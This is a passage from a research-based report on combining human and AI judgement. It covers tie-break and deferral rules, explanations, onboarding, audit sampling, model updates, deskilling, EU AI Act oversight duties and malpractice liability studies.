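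The main results also assume that the algorithm knows exactly which advice each user will accept. The researchers report that TeamRules still did better than the alternatives when it had to estimate this. But real users might react to the selection itself. They might trust advice more because it is rare, or take silence as a sign that the AI agrees with them.

### A second person instead of advice

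*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed rule that requires no model of the user. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

For a yes/no question, let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. When the AI acts as adviser and disagrees with the person, let g be the share of its right advice that the person accepts and w the share of its wrong advice. If all errors are independent, the accuracies are

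adviser = p·a + p(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − p)·a·g
tie-break = p·a + p(1 − a)·p + (1 − p)·a·p

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is.

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI 85%, and the person accepts 70% of the AI's right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. The adviser arrangement is then right in 0.680 + 0.072 + 0.119 = 87.1% of cases. The tie-break is right in 0.680 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 91.2%, but needs a second person for the 29% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree. It does better because the second person settles 80% of disagreements correctly, while the advised person settles only about 66% correctly.

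### Correlated errors shrink the gain

A case that misleads one person will often mislead the next. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the tie-break formula to correlated answers. It measures the correlation with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The table compares independent errors with an invented example in which kappa is 0.3 between the first person and the AI and 0.4 between the two people.

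| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| AI as adviser | 87.1% | 85.8% |
| Tie-break | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Cases needing a second person | 29% | 20% |

With correlated errors, the tie-break is barely better than the AI alone and slightly worse than having the AI advise a person. When the first person is wrong, the second is right only 48% of the time instead of 80%, so the two people often outvote an AI that was right. The comparison favors the advised person because the table still assumes that they accept 70% of right advice and only 40% of wrong advice.

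Real people seem to use advice less well than that. Berger and colleagues compared the two arrangements on ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting re-arrest. When the AI disagreed with them, people accepted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its incorrect advice. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

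The tie-break was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). If the observed rates applied to the example of 1,000 cases, the tie-break would get about 854 right, compared with 831 for the advised person and 850 for the AI alone. The tie-break can therefore be more accurate than advice even when it improves little on the AI.

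In four of the datasets, some people also saw explanations of the AI's advice. The tie-break did better than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the tie-breaker's accuracy was close to chance.

All of these judgements came from real people, but no one worked under the tie-break rule, because the researchers paired answers that people had given separately. A tie-breaker who knows that a case is disputed might take more care, or might try to guess which answer came from the AI.

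The tie-break also used more human work in this comparison, because it needed a second person on between a fifth and a half of the cases. *The hybrid confirmation tree* compares the tie-break with a majority vote of three people without AI. On six datasets, the tie-break was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the vote and used 28–44% fewer human judgements. But the tie-break was less accurate than the AI alone on all six.

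A hospital could reduce the cost by having trainees judge first and using senior doctors only as tie-breakers. People in the bottom third gained 17 points more from a tie-breaker in the top third than from AI advice. Much of this gain comes from the better doctor's skill.

### When only the hard cases remain

A deferral rule relies on how people performed when they saw every kind of case. Once the AI takes the easy ones, doctors may tire faster or lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. They may also improve because they have more time for each patient. In the example, the person was right on 80% of the 300 unsure cases. If that accuracy fell below 72%, the advised pair would do better than deferral. If it fell below 67%, the AI alone would also do better than deferral.

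Past records can't show which of these will happen. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance changes, and cites a method from the same year that accounts for fatigue. But such methods still need data on how people respond to the new mix of cases.

The MASAI breast-screening trial doesn't provide such data, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, even the easy ones. The delegation rule for chest X-rays described earlier gave many cases to the AI alone, but the researchers calculated its results without trying it in a clinic.

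### Too few human answers

Training data usually include the right answer for each case but rarely what a particular doctor would have said. Mozannar and Sontag's loss reduces this problem because it depends only on whether the person was right, not on which wrong answer they gave. In the photograph test, they trained a model on human answers for 5,000 images, then used it to predict whether a person would have been right on 50,000 others. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the same shortage of human answers for groups of experts.

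Deferral also makes the shortage worse over time. Once the AI decides a kind of case, nobody learns how well a person would have decided it, which is another form of selective labels. An organisation can keep the rule up to date by sending a small random sample of cases to both the AI and a person. The tie-break avoids the problem because a person judges every case and the rule isn't fitted to data.

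### Errors that fall on one group

Deferring cases to a person can widen the gap in error rates between groups, even when the person treats the groups alike. Suppose an AI wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts in one dialect and 10% in another, and a perfect moderator reviews every post the AI classifies with low confidence. If the AI makes all its mistakes in the first dialect with high confidence and all those in the second with low confidence, the moderator corrects only the mistakes in the second. The error rates become 30% and 0%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 30.

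Mozannar and Sontag found a similar effect in a test with tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They compared how often harmless tweets were flagged when they were in African-American English and when they were not. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the AI alone and 3 points for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both groups. A rule that combined the two by comparing confidences widened the gap to 44.9 points. With a different simulated moderator, who was less accurate on tweets not in African-American English, the rule produced a gap of 15.1 points.

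The joint training did not significantly reduce the gap. But it adjusts the AI and the deferral rule together, so a developer could add a limit on the gap for the whole system. Checking the AI and the moderators separately would not have revealed the problem.

### When a person has to decide

Berger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Deferral is hard to reconcile with a law that requires a person to make each decision, because the AI makes the final decision in some cases. TeamRules leaves every decision to the person. With the tie-break, the AI's answer stands only if at least one person has independently reached the same answer, which is a stronger check than asking a person to approve an answer the AI has already shown them.

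But the tie-break can also overrule the first person, who may be the doctor treating the patient. If the law or the hospital holds that doctor responsible, the doctor needs the right to reject the result, and the tie-break's accuracy figures would then no longer apply.

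## Tests of telling users where the AI fails

Even when a person makes every decision with the AI's output on the screen, an error analysis can help by showing them when to follow the AI. Researchers have tested three ways to do this. A *reason* comes with a single output and indicates why the AI gave it, for instance by highlighting words. A *description* states where the AI tends to fail, such as on very short reviews. *Practice* means working through selected cases and learning after each one whether the person and the AI were right.

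### Reasons for a single output

Many early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. But in every study tabulated in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the AI alone was better than the people it advised, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. Even meaningless explanations can have this effect. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment (described by Guo and colleagues), people who saw the AI's label with randomly highlighted words trusted it more and were more accurate than people who saw only the label.

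Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 per condition. Each participant judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the AI's LSAT answer.

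| Task | People alone (pilot study) | AI alone | Relative gain in accuracy from the AI's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 87% | 84% | about 9% |
| Book reviews | 85% | 84% | 2% |
| LSAT questions | 67% | 65% | 20% |

The pairs achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but explanations didn't measurably improve it. On beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Given the size of the groups, the highlights are unlikely to have raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point.

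On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews that the AI got wrong, explanations raised accuracy by about 5%. Most people found those reviews easy, so they may have noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

Better explanations didn't help either. On beer reviews, 53% of participants called the explanations useful when a researcher had chosen the highlighted phrases, compared with 38% for automatic highlights, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers also tried giving arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve.

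The AI's confidence may have left little for explanations to add. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 where it was more confident and on 18 of the other 25, so seven of its eight mistakes were in the low-confidence half. But because the AI was still right on 72% of that half, rejecting its answers there would help only people who could do better than 72% themselves.

### Persuasion and discrimination

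Bansal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the LSAT data and found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but that this caused little loss. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced it. As with the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues had to infer the "human" answers, so the exact split between the two losses is uncertain.

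The earlier example of 1,000 cases shows why persuasion alone is not enough. The person rejects the AI's answer in 105 cases, and the AI is right in 45 of them. If an explanation persuaded the person to switch in a third of these cases, regardless of who was right, it would correct 15 errors and cause 20 new ones. To correct as many errors as it caused, it would have to be a third more persuasive when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

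Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations to show how the AI's answers relate to the right ones. Highlights show which words influenced an answer, but users also need to know how often such answers are right. They add that people may follow the AI in the wrong cases because they misjudge their own accuracy. If so, feedback on their performance could help. Radiologists with realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI, which fits this suggestion but doesn't show that teaching such beliefs would have the same effect.

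### Short descriptions of the AI's behaviour

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested descriptions such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers assigned each of 225 online workers to one of three tasks, which they did without AI, with AI, or with AI and descriptions. Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers invented the AI's answers, which were right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases in one group where the AI was weak, and one of five in another. The descriptions appeared only beside cases from the two weak groups.

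| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI (95% interval) | Effect on weak groups, compared with AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher | none detected |
| Satellite images | clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | no significant difference | none detected |
| Bird species | two wrens; two woodpeckers | 0 to 16 points higher | higher accuracy on woodpeckers |

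Overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any task between people who had the AI with descriptions and people who had only the AI. This comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions, but with about 25 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

Telling users where the AI fails worked most clearly for the woodpeckers. People without AI could tell the two species apart, but those who saw the AI's answers without a warning often followed its mistakes. A warning that the AI confused the two species removed this harm. On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate alone and corrected the AI without being warned.

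With the hotel reviews, people knew the AI was probably wrong but seemed unsure what to do about it. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20% of a group, the opposite answer is right on 80%. The descriptions didn't measurably improve participants' accuracy on these reviews, so few of them can have consistently chosen the opposite answer. A message such as "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better.

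Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that descriptions of the AI's weak groups made people trust it more on the other cases, where it was 95% accurate. On the hotel reviews, most of the improvement over working without AI came from those cases, but people who had the AI without descriptions also improved on them, so the evidence for this effect is weak. The descriptions didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI.

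### Teaching by example

Users can also learn the AI's weaknesses through practice before they start work. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) assume that people compare a new case with similar ones they remember, and otherwise rely on their initial opinion. Their algorithm selects practice cases one at a time, adding the case that would most reduce such a learner's errors.

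The test used questions about short passages of text and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. For each of nine practice questions, participants gave an answer, saw the right answer and the AI's, looked at two contrasting examples, and wrote down a lesson such as "AI is bad at chemistry". They then got 15 new questions and could answer each one themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

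The 50 people who had this training scored 58.2 out of 100 on a measure of how closely the wording of their answers matched the correct answers. An untrained group of the same size scored 57.6. The untrained group could see the AI's answers during the test, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Half of the trained participants wrote accurate lessons, and they scored about nine points higher than the others. They may have been more careful readers to begin with, and their scores suggest that they hardly used the lessons to decide when to trust the AI. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so participants who handed over questions at random would average 47 on them. Those who handed over only questions on topics the AI was good at would score 100. Participants with accurate lessons scored 53 on the questions they handed over, which isn't clearly better than random.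 On the questions they answered themselves, they scored 74, compared with 61 for participants with inaccurate lessons.

### Rules learned from data

In that experiment, people had to work out the rule for themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, instead learn the rules from data and put them into words. Their method, IntegrAI, works in three steps:

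1. **Collect behaviour.** The researchers record how people answer alone and when they adopt the AI's answer.
2. **Find regions.** A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. The algorithm then looks for a neighbourhood in which always following the AI, or always ignoring it, would prevent the most errors compared with what people already do. It adds one region at a time and limits each region's size.
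3. **Describe them.** A language model reads summaries of 15 cases from inside a region and five from outside, then writes a description. The algorithm looks for cases that the description fits wrongly or misses, adds them to the examples, and asks for a new description.

For example, the first description of one region mentioned highways at night but not that they were nearly empty. After the algorithm added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description was revised to specify clear, uncongested highways at night.

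During training, called onboarding, participants judged a case from each region, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of the region and how accurate people and the AI were there. The researchers tested this on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred road images and answering exam questions from the MMLU test set, with GPT-3.5 as the AI for the questions. Some participants also saw the matching rule as a recommendation beside each answer while doing the tasks.

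| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Same, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Same, after onboarding and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Same, with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons), and the person and AI together did better than either alone. It had no measurable effect on the exam questions. Recommendations during the work didn't significantly help on either task. On the exam questions, accuracy was about 5 points lower when people got recommendations without onboarding, a difference that could be due to chance, and they took 6 seconds longer per question.

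It is unclear how much the descriptions contributed to the improvement on traffic lights. Another group saw no descriptions but practised with feedback on cases chosen by an older method, and reached 80.4%. That is 2.2 points below full onboarding, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice alone might have worked nearly as well.

### Why teaching failed with a language model

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding hadn't helped with the exam questions. A language model's errors might be too scattered to teach, so they judged each possible pattern by two numbers:

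coverage = errors in the group / all errors
error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

If a model makes 100 errors, a group with 20 wrong and 30 right answers has a coverage of 20% (20/100) and an error ratio of 0.67 (20/30). A pattern is worth remembering if its coverage is high and worth acting on if its error ratio is high. The researchers set the minimum ratio at 0.5, so at least a third of the answers in each group are wrong.

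Such patterns did exist. In the health questions from MMLU, two subjects met this standard and accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. But automatic methods had mixed success finding patterns the researchers already knew about. Showing a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close to finding these patterns in some tests, while IntegrAI did not. The earlier participants may therefore have learned poor rules.

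Researchers' measures of success may also have hidden what people learned. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching people the patterns helped them predict when the model would fail but didn't make the human-AI pair more accurate. A person may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. In a group with an error ratio of 0.5, the model is right two times out of three. Participants in the exam experiment answered only 53% of questions correctly when working alone, so ignoring the model on such a group would usually have made them less accurate. Before warning users about a group, an organisation should therefore compare the AI's accuracy in that group with the users' own, as IntegrAI does.

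Users may not discover these patterns without help. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, participants bid about the same whether the AI had failed on easy or hard diagrams. The researchers recommend testing whether the effect depends on how easily people can learn the error pattern.

### Would professionals respond differently?

The studies of explanations, descriptions and onboarding by Bansal, Cabrera and Mozannar all used online workers. Cabrera and colleagues expect that professionals might notice AI failures more often without help or be less influenced by descriptions. If so, descriptions would help professionals less.

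In the chest X-ray experiment, an uncertain prediction could be a reason to raise or lower an estimate, depending on what the radiologist had already seen. A short warning such as "be careful with uncertain predictions" therefore wouldn't tell a radiologist which way to adjust. Practice with feedback might teach this better than a rule, but radiologists would need many cases with reliable answers.

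Professionals may also disregard good advice, as clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did. Telling them only where the AI fails could lead them to disregard more of it, so they might also need to know where the AI is reliable.

### Must an explanation make the answer easier to check?

*In Search of Verifiability*, the 2023 review mentioned earlier, argues that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Mozannar and colleagues likewise suggest that explanations often fail because using them to check an answer takes more effort than doing the task alone. If a program reports that a contract contains a certain clause and shows the page, a lawyer can check this in seconds. A list of the words that influenced the program would be much less useful, because the lawyer would still have to look for the clause.

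The LSAT results fit this argument. The researchers wrote a plausible explanation supporting whatever answer the AI gave, right or wrong, so a participant had to do much of the reasoning again to find a flaw. Among participants who mentioned using explanations, only 2% said they used them to check the AI on the LSAT questions, compared with 17% on the reviews.

But making an answer easier to check doesn't always make people more accurate. Highlights in a short review are easy to compare with the text, yet they didn't improve accuracy overall. About 30% of the review participants who mentioned explanations said they used them to read faster. In the traffic-light experiment, the AI drew a box around what it had detected, which showed people where to look. Before onboarding, people with this help were no more accurate than people working without the AI. This may be partly because the images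 were blurred, and because a box can help someone check a false alarm but not find a traffic light the AI missed.

There is also evidence that explanations can help without making individual answers easier to check. Bansal and colleagues cite a medical model whose overall rules were visible to doctors. One rule implied that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, which made the doctors suspect that the model had learned a misleading pattern. They could suspect this without knowing whether any particular patient would survive. The claim that explanations help only by making answers easier to check is therefore too strong, although it may hold for explanations of single outputs.

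### What makes a description usable

Automatic methods don't guarantee that their descriptions of where an AI fails are true. Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on simulated people and AI systems whose strong and weak areas they had set. The regions it found scored 0.41 for exam questions but only 0.06 for road images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the areas they had set. A developer should therefore test each description on new cases before showing it to users.

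A description of where the AI fails also has to be short and specific. One of the recommendations for the exam questions described the AI as often wrong on "different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". A user can hardly remember such a list or see what the topics have in common. Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting descriptions to failures that are common or serious, partly because people start to ignore constant warnings.

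Users must be able to recognise when a description applies. In the bird experiment, the researchers knew every bird's species and could place the warning beside the right pictures. In practice, the species is not known in advance, so the warning would have to depend on something visible, such as the AI answering "red-headed woodpecker". A rule about "difficult images" would leave users to guess which images are difficult.

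Finally, a description of where the AI fails can become false when the model is updated. On a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills that met their standard for GPT-3.5 but only one for the later GPT-4o. After a switch to GPT-4o, at least four of the five warnings would have been out of date, and users who still followed them would have rejected mostly correct answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest repeating the error analysis after every update and giving users the new descriptions with the new model.

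## Oversight of human-AI decisions in use

Warnings, deferral rules and training go out of date when the AI, the cases or the staff change. An organisation can notice this only if it keeps the right records, and it can't recreate most of them later.

### What to record

For every case, the organisation should save the AI's input data, its output, the version that produced the output, and the final decision. Saving the input data matters because databases change, and these changes cast doubt on some of the recalculated risk scores in Allegheny County.

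Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI's advice is too much work to do in every case, so the organisation can do it for a random sample, such as one case in 20. The sampled cases also need a reference standard. If the outcome will not become known, a second expert can judge the case without seeing the AI's output or the first decision.

The sample has to include cases on which the person and the AI agreed. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a hospital that rechecked only disagreements would miss all 50 shared errors. The hospital may still sample some cases more heavily than others if it weights them to correct for this. If it rechecks one in ten of the cases that the AI marks as unsure and one in 50 of those marked as confident, each rechecked unsure case counts as ten cases and each rechecked confident case counts as 50.

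Asking people for a first judgement can change how they use the advice, as it did with the veterinary radiologists. The organisation can measure this effect because the cases that require a first judgement are chosen at random. To do so, it also gets second readings for a random sample of cases without a first judgement, then compares the two error rates.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose 5% of joint decisions have been wrong in the past, and a hospital wants to notice a rise to 7%. The number of sampled cases it needs is roughly

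n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The result is about 1,030 cases, or ten weeks of work at 20 cases per working day. If the old rate is itself an estimate from a sample, the hospital needs about 2,200 cases from before the change and 2,200 from after it. Mistakes in 5% of the reference labels would also roughly double the 1,030.

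Finding out which kind of error has become more common takes more cases. In the example, the person gave up a correct answer in 40 of the 100 cases where only the person was right. The hospital would need about 190 such cases to notice a rise from 40% to 50%. Only one case in ten is of this kind, so it would have to sample about 1,900 cases.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests each month's new sample at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes.

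If the error rate rises, the sampled first judgements help explain why. If staff and the AI are each as accurate alone as before, and make mistakes on the same cases as often as before, staff have probably started to use the AI's advice less well. If first judgements have become worse, either the cases are harder or the staff are less skilled. Giving staff some older cases with known answers can distinguish between these explanations.

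### Updates that break what users have learned

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients.

Among 1,000 patients, the old version of the AI makes 50 errors and the new version makes 20. If the doctor caught all 50 of the old version's errors but accepts all 20 of the new version's, switching to the better AI raises her own errors from zero to 20.

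Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here that is 930 of 950, or 98%. The 20 new errors could still do harm if they fall on cases where staff have stopped checking the AI's answers, so a hospital should look at where the errors fall as well as at the score.

One experiment used the Marvin assembly-line game to test how updates to an AI affect its users' performance. For some workers, an update after 75 of 150 rounds raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced no new errors, these workers did better than those whose Marvin stayed the same. When it introduced new errors, they did worse, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

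Ordinary retraining can change many of a model's answers. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then another on 5,000. The second ranked patients by risk more accurately (0.77 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it was right on only 40% of the cases the first had got right. If the first model was right on more than about 62% of all cases, the second must have given more wrong yes/no answers overall.

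A developer can reduce this problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. With a penalty weight of 1, each of those cases counts twice. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility meant a larger loss.

### Do people lose their skills?

People who rely on an AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced an AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at these centres, before and after the AI was introduced. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795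 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The drop is probably not due to chance, but lost skill is only one possible explanation. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the AI, and different patients came in the two periods. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more examinations after the AI arrived, so tiredness may have contributed. Nobody examined the patients twice, so the study can't show how many adenomas the doctors missed.

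The trainees in the lung-scan experiment by He and colleagues still did better than others when they no longer had AI. They were novices who had used it for 15 scans, so this result doesn't contradict the Polish one. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI and then test them all on the same cases without it.

An organisation can check whether people are losing skill by sampling the judgements they make before they see the AI's advice. But people may try less hard when they know the advice is coming, so some of the sampled cases should come without any.

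### Testing whether people know something the AI doesn't

If the person in a human-AI pair has no useful information that the AI lacks, oversight can hardly improve its decisions. Comparing accuracies doesn't settle this, because a person can know something important and still make worse decisions overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that looks for the information directly. It works as follows:

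1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors people made on these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two human decisions but leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
5. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions have fewer errors than the real ones, breaking ties at random. This share is the p-value.

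If people know nothing useful beyond the recorded data, swapping their decisions for two patients with identical records shouldn't tend to add or remove errors. If swapping usually adds errors, people must have been telling such patients apart.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared these decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. Admission counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Discharge counted as wrong if the patient died or had to return within 30 days.

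| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The score is more accurate than the doctors, but the doctors seem to use information that it leaves out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would change the number of errors in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it would add errors (p < 0.001). The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

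In a sample of only 100 pairs, six were informative, and the doctors had decided correctly in five of them. Coin tosses would get all six right with a probability of 1/64 and exactly five with a probability of 6/64. Counting five right as half, because it ties with the doctors, gives 1/64 + 3/64 = 4/64, or about 6%, which is too high to be convincing. So a failed test may only mean that the sample was too small.

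The test also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a patient's bleeding would have stopped by itself at home, but a specialist treated it because the patient was in hospital. The admission would then look well informed. The researchers expect this problem to be limited, because specialists decided on treatment separately and the data include later returns to hospital.

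In an audit, an organisation could match cases by the AI's output alone and use the sampled first judgements as the human decisions. A positive result would show that people have useful information that this AI's output lacks. It wouldn't show that they use that information well once they see the AI's advice, or that a system with more data couldn't learn it.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary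 competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. They will apply to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

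Canada has a comparable rule for its federal departments, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It requires that a person make the final decision when the likely impact is high and that departments monitor the outcomes of their systems.

The AI Act also requires users to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many error analyses. The breast-screening trial, for instance, counted cancers that appeared up to two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. The Act doesn't require the logs to include the judgement a person made before seeing the system's advice.

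### Could an error analysis show that oversight works?

Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch, but an error analysis can measure what they achieve. In the example of 1,000 cases, the AI made 150 errors. The person corrected 60 of them but also rejected 45 correct answers, so oversight removed a net 15 errors. Whether that is effective depends on how serious the corrected errors were compared with the ones the person introduced.

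The fewer errors an AI makes, the harder it is to measure how often an overseer catches them. If the AI errs on 1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten errors. An overseer who catches six of them might have a true success rate between 26% and 88%. An organisation could instead plant 100 wrong outputs among old cases, or among new ones if it corrects them before anyone acts on them. Catching 60 of those would narrow the range to about 50–70%. But people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

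This evidence would be much stronger than proof that staff took a course or had a button to reject the output. But it would apply only to the kinds of error tested, so the organisation couldn't use it to claim that overseers would catch an unfamiliar failure.

### Who gets the blame

Giving a person the final say can also shift liability to that person. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient.

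Doctors may also face more blame for disagreeing with an AI, as Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported later that month. The research behind the report, led by Michael Bernstein, appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

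| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| nothing | just over 56% |
| it also missed the bleed | 50% |
| it also missed the bleed, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| it found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. Learning the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient, and Bernstein suggests that people otherwise assume AI is always right. That can't fully explain the drop from 50% to 33%, because those jurors already knew the AI had missed the bleed. If its all-clear results were rarely wrong, they may have taken its miss as a sign that the bleed was unusually hard to see.

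Bernstein's group then tested whether the order of work matters, in a study published in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people acting as jurors read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning. The difference was 22 percentage points (95% interval about 11 to 33).

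The second reading protected the radiologist but didn't help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The study also can't separate the effect of reading twice from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality. The jurors were all online participants who read a short description, without lawyers or discussion.

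A hospital that adopts this procedure would record the first judgements that an error analysis needs. But radiologists who commit to an answer first may reject more good advice from the AI. The record could also hurt a doctor in court if it shows that they found a bleed and then changed their mind because of the AI.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The table shows how reasonable 1,202 American adults found the doctor's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

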